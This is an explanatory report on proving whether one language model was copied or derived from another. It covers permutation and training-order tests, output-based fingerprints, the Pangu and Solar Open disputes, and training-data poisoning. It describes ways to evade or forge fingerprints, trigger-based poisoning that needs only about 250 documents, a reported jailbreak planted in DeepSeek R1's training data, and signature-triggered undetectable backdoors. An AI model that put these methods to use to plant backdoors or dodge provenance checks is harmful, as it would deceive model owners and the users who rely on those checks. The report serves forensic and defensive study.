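The permutation test uses shuffled versions of Halden's own model as its comparison group, so nobody has to measure pairs of unrelated models first, as people did in the Pangu dispute. The p-value is valid even if Halden and Corvin trained on identical text, because the text doesn't affect which unit ends up in which position. The proof assumes nothing about Corvin's training, but it does require Halden's training to have treated the units alike. Using a different learning rate for each position, for example, would violate that requirement.

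### Testing the order on real models

Zhu and colleagues get p-values far below 0.01 without millions of shuffles by pairing each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, using every unit once. In a derived model, most units pair with the unit in the same position, whereas in an independent model the pairing is random. The program measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, then calculates the p-value from the known distribution of that measure for random orders.

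The program then combines the layers' p-values with Fisher's method, which computes −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …) and finds the probability of getting a total at least that large by chance. For example, three layers with p-values of 0.1 each give a combined p-value of about 0.03. The models in the main experiment had 32 layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. According to the developers' documentation, 69 pairs were related and 141 were not. The tests identified every related pair. In the reported results for Llama 2 and its fine-tuned versions, the combined p-values were about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, which is the limit of the computer's number format. One of these versions, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than 600,000 times the amount in the watermark experiment.

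The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the initial random weights and the order of the data. They compared the pair using four versions of the test at each of four stages of training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, roughly the spread expected by chance, so similar training did not make the models look related.

They also ran one of the tests on Miqu. Miqu's p-value against Llama 2's 70-billion-weight model was again at the computer's limit, while two independent models of the same size scored 0.54 and 0.57. This supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model. It also shows why Halden has to rule out a shared public ancestor, because any two descendants of Llama 2 should give a similar result.

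A thief can evade the exact test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to address this. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and the model multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets. Halden can pair its units with Corvin's twice, once using only the gate results and once using only the up results. If Corvin shuffled a stolen model, both pairings will reveal the same shuffle. If the models are independent, the two pairings should be unrelated.

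This second test has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It also works on models with different architectures and can compare individual layers. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This would help Halden if Corvin had stolen only part of a model and trained the rest itself.

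### Evidence in the order of the training data

Corvin may keep its weights private and offer only a chat service. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a second random choice, the order of the training data, leaves traces in a model's behaviour. Developers normally shuffle this data, and a model tends to remember what it saw late in training better than what it saw early. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

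To run the test, Halden takes a random sample of passages from its training data and looks up when each one was used in training. It then measures the probability that Corvin's model assigns to each passage. If Corvin's model derives from Halden's, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to the later passages. If the models are independent, there should be no connection between training order and probability, because Halden shuffled the data at random and Corvin's model would contain no trace of that shuffle.

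The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's rank in the training order and its rank by probability. Suppose Halden tests five passages in the order it trained on them, and Corvin's model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from least to most probable. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible rankings, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or higher, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07.

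The effect is much weaker in real models, where correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a million passages, unrelated models would typically give a correlation of about 0.001, positive or negative, and a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times that size.

Much of the noise arises because some passages are easy for any model to predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce it with a reference model that they know to be independent of the owner's. For each passage they use

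log(probability under the suspect) − log(probability under the reference)

in place of the suspect's probability alone. This cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open families, Pythia and OLMo, with one billion to 12 billion weights. They used 100,000 tokens of training text for each Pythia model and five million for each OLMo model. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three of the exceptions, with p-values above 10⁻⁵, were small Pythia models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. Their average error in predicting text corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1% or less, compared with about 5% for the models they came from.

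The test also appears to have found a mistake in the documentation for one Pythia model. The documentation says the developers trained the model on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test's p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ suggests they used the version with duplicates.

Long further training weakens the trace but does not necessarily remove it. One OLMo model was trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test based on the data order in that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. This required 64 million tokens of queries. For a model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, 256 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

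Many commercial services return only text, not probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated such a service by estimating the probabilities from the tokens the model chose, and still got low p-values. But Halden would have to send pieces of its own training data to its rival Corvin, which might notice a customer submitting millions of tokens of unconnected text.

### When the owner has only published text

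Sometimes Halden cannot query the suspect model and has only the text it produced, such as posts from an automated social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this situation.

The test that needs less computation counts how many eight-token sequences in the text also occur in each batch of the owner's training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. The researchers say it needs several hundred thousand tokens, but their detailed results suggest it needs more. With text straight from the owner's unmodified model, the median p-value was still 0.30 at 640,000 tokens, falling to 0.025 at 1.28 million and 0.002 at 6.4 million. A single social media account is unlikely to supply that much text.

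The other method repeats the last part of the owner's training several times, with the data in a new random order each time. If the text came from the owner's model, the original should assign it a higher probability than the retrained versions do. On very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a model with seven billion weights, only two alternative versions were available for comparison. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but only half of the trials gave values between 0.000001 and 0.06, so a single trial would be a poor basis for an accusation. In the experiments on small models, the method also failed after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

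All these tests require an accurate record of the training order. A witness should hold a dated hash of that record so that Halden cannot later search for an order that happens to fit the suspect model. An outside expert would also need to see some of the training data, which many developers refuse to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

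### Recognising a model by its unusual mistakes

Two methods from 2026 need no record of training. One, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), tests a suspect model with 40 multiple-choice questions. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for inherited variations.

Stemma compares the suspect model's answers with the original model's wrong answers, because most capable models give the same correct ones. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the original consistently and confidently answers wrongly, and for which an unrelated model rarely chooses the same wrong answer. It asks the suspect each question four times, with the options in different positions, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's choices. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B matched the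 original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched it on ten.

Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a false positive rate of 1%, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while the best of four earlier methods detected 19.4%. Stemma was also robust to changes in how a service presents a model, such as different instructions or settings, detecting 93.5% of related pairs in a separate test. Unlike the permutation and training-order tests, it gets its false positive rate from a benchmark, not a proof. Because 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs is fewer than seven, the threshold depends on a handful of the most similar unrelated pairs.

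In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examine what a given level of similarity means. They give a model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and record the 20 tokens it ranks as most likely to come next. For each prompt, they divide the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists of 20 that share ten tokens contain 30 distinct tokens, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Because some words are common whatever the prompt, they also measure the overlap between lists for different prompts and subtract it.

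| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Average overlap | After subtracting common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data looked at least as similar as models that shared weights. The top two rows each cover only three pairs, but Wu and colleagues again found high overlaps among models that three organisations had trained on the same public collection of text. If Corvin and Halden bought the same data, their models could have a high TokenPrint score even if neither company copied the other's weights.

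The method was better at narrowing down a list of candidates than at identifying the exact original. Wu and colleagues took five models that DeepSeek had made from existing Qwen and Llama models and searched for the original of each among 33 candidates. The original ranked first for one model and second for the other four. Close relatives of the original often scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues therefore say that nobody should use Stemma as the sole basis for attributing a model or taking action against its maker. They did not test it against a developer who tries to evade it. Wu and colleagues likewise offer TokenPrint as a source of hypotheses, not as standalone proof. A high score on either would give Halden reason to investigate Corvin further, for example by asking a court to order access to the weights so that an expert could run a permutation test.

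### Why detecting distillation is a different finding

A distilled model has none of its teacher's weights, and tests differ in how they classify it. Zhu and colleagues count a student model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, so a low p-value on their exact test is evidence of shared weights, not of distillation. Tests on outputs can't separate the two as cleanly. Zhang and colleagues include distillation as a type of relationship in their benchmark, and the training-order test might also detect a student that learned from Halden's answers, since it is not strictly independent of Halden's training run. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would watermark their text with a secret pattern in word choice. Xakep.ru's *Тайные послания. Как работает текстовая стеганография с LLM* (2026) warns that models distilled from Claude may reproduce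 the pattern, which could expose the copying but also make it harder to tell which model wrote a text. Finding the pattern in Corvin's answers would show at most that Corvin had trained on text from Claude, possibly collected from public websites.

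## Whether marks can be erased and innocent developers accused

Researchers have mostly tried lineage tests on models whose origins the makers had no reason to hide. Corvin has a strong reason to remove the evidence if it stole Halden's model, and it needs protection from a false match if it did not.

### Ordinary training and deliberate removal

One common mark is a secret question and answer that the owner trains into the model. Suppose Halden trains its model to reply "turnip" when someone asks which bird guards the copper gate. If Corvin's chat service gives the same reply, Halden has evidence of copying without seeing any weights. Researchers usually call such pairs fingerprints, although the owner adds them deliberately, like a watermark.

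Ordinary further training does not always remove a mark. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning removed none of the planted answers under three schemes. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports a different result for what appears to be one of the same schemes, Instructional Fingerprint. After fine-tuning on a collection of conversations, none of the planted answers survived in models with one billion and three billion weights, and 40% survived in a model with eight billion. The material used for fine-tuning can matter too. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), a version of Llama 3 further trained on Italian was harder to tell from independent models. A claim that a mark survives fine-tuning therefore holds only for training similar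 to what the researchers tried.

Deliberate removal works much better than fine-tuning. The two methods in *Inhibitory Attacks* suppressed 90% to 100% of the planted answers under all three schemes, including those that fine-tuning had left intact.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test. It considers a thief who runs a stolen model as a public service, knows how the marking scheme works but not the owner's secret questions, and has no other model as good. The researchers attacked ten schemes, using Llama and Qwen models with about one billion and eight billion weights, and measured how much accuracy the models kept after the attacks on four tests of mathematics, science, factual recall and following instructions.

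Their headline figure is the share of the owner's questions that no longer produce a recognisable answer. It was 100% for eight schemes, 94% for one called EditMF, and 65% for a scheme that marks the model's style of writing on chosen subjects. The figures depend on how strictly the owner checks. An owner who insists that the reply begin with the exact planted answer is easy to evade, while one who accepts the answer anywhere in the reply, or only a keyword from it, is harder to evade. For the six schemes that plant answers, the results with lenient checks were:

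| Scheme | Headline failure rate | Failure rate with a lenient check | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprint | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 100% | 100% | about 5% |
| Chain&Hash | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| FPEdit | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | about 95% on a Qwen model, 70% on a Llama model | minimal |

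Two other schemes, ProFLingo and RoFL, search for strings of text to which the owner's model already responds in an unusual way, without planting anything in the model. These strings look so unlike normal questions that a service can recognise and refuse them. Doing so made both schemes fail completely and barely affected ordinary users.

Nasery and colleagues conclude that a thief can bypass these schemes completely, but an owner can sometimes still win when most of the planted questions fail. The model in the Chain&Hash experiment carried 128 planted questions, so about six would still work if 95% failed. If an innocent model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, independently of the others, the probability of six or more matches would be about 1 in 200 million. Halden could still win a case with that evidence, but it would lose if all 16 of its own questions failed.

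New schemes also tend to do better in their inventors' tests than in other researchers' tests. *Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that its scheme, which gives the model's text a statistical pattern on particular subjects, withstood every adversary its designers tested. The scheme that Nasery and colleagues defeated 65% of the time works on the same principle. They found that its pattern also appeared in answers on other subjects, where a thief could study it.

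### What removal leaves in the weights

A thief can alter a service's replies without changing the weights, as the methods in *Inhibitory Attacks* do. A court expert who obtained the files from Corvin could still test them and get the same result as if the replies had never been altered. If planted questions fail on a chat service, that is therefore weak evidence that Corvin is innocent.

Evidence in the weights appears harder to disturb. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared Qwen models with versions that various developers had fine-tuned from them, using four measures of weight similarity. Nearly every score was above 0.99, and adding random noise to the weights barely changed the scores. But random noise is a weak test, because a thief who knows which measure Halden uses can look for a change that lowers that measure without affecting the model's answers. Shuffling the hidden units does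 this to the exact permutation test.

A thief could also distil the stolen model into a new one, and no comparison of weights would link the two. Distillation costs far more than filtering replies, and the new model may be less capable. Lineage tests are therefore most useful against thieves who want to avoid the cost of training a new model, as many who steal weights presumably do.

### Forging a claim of ownership

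A dishonest Halden could wait for Corvin to release a model and then invent a mark that the model already contains. This is simple with the kind of watermark that Uchida and colleagues proposed, which uses a secret row of numbers to read each bit of a message from the weights. The forger chooses a message and draws a random row for each bit. If a row gives the wrong bit, he corrects it by reversing the sign of every number in the row.

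Suppose three of Corvin's weights are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and the forger wants the first bit to be 1. He draws the row 1, 1, −3. The sum is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the bit is 0. He reverses the signs to get −1, −1, 3, which makes the sum 0.1 and the bit 1. About half the rows need this correction, and afterwards all 256 bits match. A court that believed he had chosen the key in advance would put the probability of coincidence at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

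Planted questions are just as easy to forge. The claimant asks Corvin's service some strange questions, writes down the replies, and says he planted them.

Some tests that compare weights are also open to forgery. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates this on HuRef, which summarises a model as a list of numbers and a picture that people can compare by eye. HuRef's result depends on a piece of input text as well as the weights. The researchers found a text that made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like a close relative of Meta's Llama2-7B, without changing either model. They offer their own method as an alternative and report that it rated unrelated models as very different.

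### Registering the mark beforehand

An honest owner can prevent the suspicion of forgery by fixing the mark before the suspect model exists. When Halden marks its model in January, it computes

commitment = Hash(key ‖ message ‖ reading rule ‖ random number)

and sends the result to an outside witness, who stores it with the date. The random number stops anyone from guessing a short message by trying every possibility. In June, Corvin releases its model. Halden now reveals the four items, and anyone can recompute the hash, compare it with the witness's copy, and read the mark in Corvin's weights. Halden could not have fitted the key to weights that did not yet exist.

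The reading rule has to state which layer to examine, how to read the bits and how many must match. Without it, Halden could try the key on each of 80 layers and report only the best result.

A claimant could cheat by registering thousands of marks and revealing only the one that happens to match. If a mark has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching an unrelated model, someone who registers 5,000 marks has about a 63% chance that at least one will match. The witness should therefore disclose how many marks each owner has registered, and the court should take that number into account when weighing a match. Longer marks also help, because no one can register enough 256-bit marks to make a chance match likely.

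A subtler fraud uses a public model that the accused developer later builds on. In January the forger fits his key to the public model and registers the key. In June Corvin releases its own fine-tuned version of that model. Corvin's model carries the registered mark, and the registration date is genuine, but the mark comes from the public model, not the forger's. Investigators can detect this by testing public models older than the registration for the mark. If any of them carries it, the claim fails.

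Chain&Hash has its own partial safeguard. According to Nasery and colleagues, it selects the planted answers through a chain of cryptographic calculations, which makes it harder for a claimant to pass off a suspect model's existing outputs as planted answers. Halden should also register a hash of its finished weights. Otherwise it could download Corvin's model, alter it slightly, present the result as an old checkpoint of its own and accuse Corvin of copying it.

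### How many innocent models a test accuses

Honest claimants can also accuse innocent developers. Suppose a model-sharing site hosts ten copied models and 100,000 others. A test that catches every copy and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will also flag about 100 of the others, so only ten of the roughly 110 flagged models, about 9%, are copies.

Published evaluations can hide this problem because researchers often test equal numbers of guilty and innocent models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, used 100 of each and notes that real proportions may differ. On such a set, if a test caught every guilty model and had a 0.1% false positive rate, more than 99% of the models it accused would be guilty.

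The reason for running the test therefore matters as much as its error rate. If Halden's logs record a transfer of two terabytes to a server that Corvin rented, an investigator might put the chance that Corvin has a copy at 50% before testing. A match on the same test would then raise it to about 99.9%. If Halden instead found Corvin by scanning 100,010 models, ten of them copies, the chance that Corvin has a copy would be 9%. A match found by scanning is a reason to look for other evidence, but a public accusation based on the match alone would usually be wrong.

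A second test reduces false accusations only if it errs for different reasons than the first. If each test wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent models and their errors are independent, both tests will flag the same innocent model only one time in a million. But two tests that both respond to shared training data may well flag the same innocent developers' models.

### What a proven error bound changes

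The risk of a false accusation also grows when an investigator compares one suspect model with many possible originals. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 1% false positive rate for each comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if the errors are independent.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare the suspect with all the candidates together. They give every model the same prompts and measure how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's. For each candidate i they compute

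tᵢ = (average distance of candidate i − average distance of all candidates) / estimated error.

Suppose five candidates have average distances of 0.60, 0.61, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.35, so the overall average is 0.55. If the estimated error is 0.01, the last candidate scores −20. To see whether chance could produce such a score, the program randomly reassigns each prompt's five distances among the candidates 1,000 times and counts how often some candidate stands out as much. If that happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, the program adds the last candidate to the list of likely sources and repeats the test on the other four. Their average is 0.60 and none is far from it, so the program stops with one name on the list.

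Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the list includes every true source with a probability of at least 95%. They tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to three billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 names. Older methods flagged more models as the pool grew. The researchers report a recall of about 0.1 for one of these methods, REEF, with 50 candidates, which they attribute to its flagging many innocent models. Their definitions of recall and of a positive result are not quite consistent, but their explanation implies that REEF cleared only about one innocent model in ten.

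The proof mainly protects owners, because it limits the chance of missing a true source. Qiu and colleagues prove less about false accusations. They show that the chance of naming any candidate is at most about 5% when all the candidates are equally distant from the suspect, but real models rarely are. Corvin's model may be closer to Halden's than to the others simply because both companies trained on legal documents. Using more prompts can increase the risk of a false accusation, because the smallest difference the test can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With four times as many prompts, the test can detect differences half as large, including differences that copying didn't cause.

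In the experiments, this did less harm than the theory allows. When the true source was not in the pool, the average p-value was above 0.85, far above the 0.05 threshold for naming anyone. Qiu and colleagues call this p-value a "Non-Infringement Score" and suggest that developers use it in their defence. A high score shows that no candidate stood out, but the true source may not have been among the candidates.

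A low score can mislead for the same reason. If Corvin and Halden both built on a public model that isn't in the pool, Halden's model may appear to be the nearest relative. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their answers, warns that false attribution is a particular danger when the right candidate is missing. It calls for supporting documents or evidence from the weights before anyone acts on a match, and for a way to contest the finding.

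A proven bound on the rate of false accusations is only as strict as the threshold the investigator chooses. At a 5% threshold, a test could accuse 5,000 of 100,000 innocent models and still meet its guarantee. To expect no more than one false accusation among those models, the investigator would have to set the threshold at 0.001% and run at least 100,000 shuffles to measure a p-value that small.

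A proof has explicit assumptions, so a developer accused on the basis of a theorem can check whether they hold. If the evidence is a benchmark, he has to make the vaguer argument that his model differs from the ones tested. The exact test on the order of hidden units protects an accused developer best, because its limit on false accusations holds however he trained his model.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

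Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model is a mixture of experts: parts of each layer consist of many small networks, only a few of which process any one token. On 4 July the group HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling converts an ordinary finished model into a mixture of experts and trains it further. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which makes the accusation, lists six authors and gives no affiliation other than HonestAGI.

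The method compares models by their attention weights, which determine how strongly each token in a text affects the others. Every layer has four tables of these weights, called query, key, value and output. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each table, which gave four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered, stretched the shorter one where two models had different numbers of layers, and measured the correlation between matching curves.

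For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Across twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Several models that developers had openly fine-tuned from others had curves almost identical to those of their parents. Yoon and colleagues also found strong similarities between Qwen1.5-MoE and the smaller model from which Alibaba had openly upcycled it. They found a similar match between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B in the feed-forward weights, which make up most of the rest of each layer.

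Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab added that the architecture was new and that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder reports that the lab also acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had licensed properly. None of this explains why the curves match. Halden could train a stolen model further on new chips in a new architecture and truthfully make the same statements about its architecture, chips and code.

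HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that commenters on developer forums doubted that standard deviations could establish that two models were related. Their doubt is reasonable, because the method reduces millions of weights at a time to one number, and a model with 48 layers yields only 192 numbers. Smooth curves also correlate easily. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5 have a correlation of 0.98 just because both rise. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so the gap between Pangu's score and those of other pairs is smaller than the range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

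One of the four measures in *Who Built This Model?*, called PDF, is very probably the HonestAGI method, which Yoon and colleagues named parameter distribution fingerprinting. PDF gave high scores when the researchers compared models of independent origin, whereas two of the other measures correctly stayed near zero. A high PDF score therefore cannot support an accusation by itself.

This weakens the evidence against Huawei but does not show that Huawei trained the model from scratch. In February 2026, Qiu and colleagues still cited the HonestAGI paper as raising questions about a model's origin. Because both models are public, researchers could get better evidence by running Zhu and colleagues' second test, which checks whether two sets of weights have the same arrangement of hidden units and works across different architectures. Huawei could also show early checkpoints and training logs.

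### Upstage's Solar Open

The South Korean company Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build national AI models, and the rules required each team to train its model from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another Korean start-up, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he had found a similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation weights, which are multipliers that keep the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. He made the claim shortly before the government was due to eliminate at least one team.

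Upstage replied the next afternoon at a public meeting. According to Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Kim also argued that any two language models would score highly on these weights.

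A small example supports him. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so all such lists point in roughly the same direction. If one model's weights are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and another's are 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, their cosine similarity is 0.98. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average, then measures whether the remaining ups and downs agree. For these lists it is −0.65, so they tend to disagree. Upstage repeated the comparison with the Pearson correlation and found that the patterns did not match, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

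Kim's other arguments varied in strength. He pointed out that only about 80,000 (41%) of the 196,000 tokens in Solar Open's vocabulary also occur in GLM's, while related models usually share more than 70%. That is some evidence of separate work, although a developer can replace a vocabulary and keep most of the weights. He also said that the disputed weights were only 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko had compared only those weights, about 400,000 out of 100 billion.

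The training records were the more important reply, because a similarity score cannot show which weights a model started from. Checkpoints that lead from random weights to the finished model would rule out copying, if they are genuine. The audience had to trust that they were, because nobody could have quickly rerun much of the training of such a large model.

Ko deleted his report and changed his argument. In a follow-up post, he said that the similarities came from nearly identical designs and training code, and that Upstage should have disclosed its use of GLM's code. Kim rejected claims of copied code, saying that the major developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have used it. He said that Upstage had used openly licensed code for running the model and had corrected the credit. On 3 January Ko apologised, saying he had thought it right to alert the public quickly,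 before checking further.

The dispute lasted three days. Yoo (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute opened a wider debate about how to manage scrutiny of national AI projects. On 15 January the government let Upstage through to the next round, though its evaluators criticised the company for not citing open-source models it had drawn on.

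Naver Cloud was eliminated in the same round. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), the government found that the company had used encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen without changing them. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that the weights belonged to the part of the model that processes images, that an analysis had found a cosine similarity of 99.51%, and that Naver admitted using them. This score is much stronger evidence of copying than the 96.8% similarity between normalisation weights. Most of an encoder's weights are spread on both sides of zero, so unrelated models score close to 0, as Bin Adil and Aamir's unrelated pair did at 0.003. Normalisation weights are nearly all positive, so a score of 96.8% on them is unremarkable.

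## Whether an alteration can pass every check

The disputes over Pangu and Solar Open were about whose weights a model contained, but a model can also be corrupt when its origin is undisputed. If Halden signed a model that already had a backdoor, a hospital that checks the files against the signed manifest will find that they all match and install the backdoored model.

People who rely on trusted references accept that a match rules out only tampering after the signature. They still find it useful because it shortens the list of suspects. Their critics reply that the most dangerous changes happen before signing, when an outsider can poison the training data, someone entitled to sign can alter the weights, or someone can interfere with the training process.

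### How few poisoned documents are enough

The figure of 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, typically on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They ran each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

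At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of documents, not their percentage of the text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. The team got the same result when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and using 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

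The figure of 250 may not apply to a commercial assistant. A behaviour more complex than producing gibberish may take more examples. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, an outsider has already poisoned a commercial model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions.

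Poisoning the training data is an unauthorised modification, even though the developer's own program wrote every weight. The attacker changed the model's behaviour without the developer's permission, just as if he had edited the files. Unlike editing the files, though, poisoning leaves no suspicious login and no earlier, clean version of the weights. A hash of the training data doesn't help either if the developer computed it after collecting the poisoned pages. The only evidence left is the documents themselves and perhaps a record of who posted them.

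### A genuine signature on an altered model

An engineer who prepares Halden's releases could fine-tune the finished model on a few hundred poisoned examples, describe this as a last round of safety training, and sign the result with a valid signature. Requiring several people to approve each release would help only if the others looked beyond the test scores, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged. Comparing the deployed model with the approved checkpoint would show no difference, because the approved checkpoint would already contain the backdoor.

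Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet the private data used in later training less strictly than text from the web. They also worry about executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

### The ByteDance intern

Interference during training is harder to check, because the weights are supposed to change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an unfinished model therefore has no stable hash to compare with.

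In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern whom it accused of sabotaging a training project. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, the company said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project.

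Accounts of the damage vary widely. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) put it at $10 million. The South China Morning Post reports that ByteDance disputed claims that it lost tens of millions of dollars and that more than 8,000 GPUs were disrupted. In November the company sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). TechNode reports that ByteDance also sought a public apology and said its official projects were unaffected.

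It is unclear how ByteDance discovered the interference or how the lawsuit ended. A hash of the weights is unlikely to have exposed it, but engineers can also discover sabotage when they investigate why training runs crash or models learn too slowly. Someone who used the same access to plant a backdoor would leave the results intact, so the engineers would have no reason to investigate.

### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

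Some backdoors are impossible to find in practice, even for an examiner who suspects one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so that applicants who pay it can get their loans by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the final digits of the amount requested.

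The company treats most of the application as a message m and the least important digits as a possible digital signature s. It then builds a signature check into the model:

decision = approve, if s is a valid signature of m; otherwise, whatever the ordinary model decides.

To help a customer, the company signs m with its secret key and writes the signature into those digits. An honest applicant has practically no chance of producing a valid signature by accident, so the model performs normally in the bank's tests.

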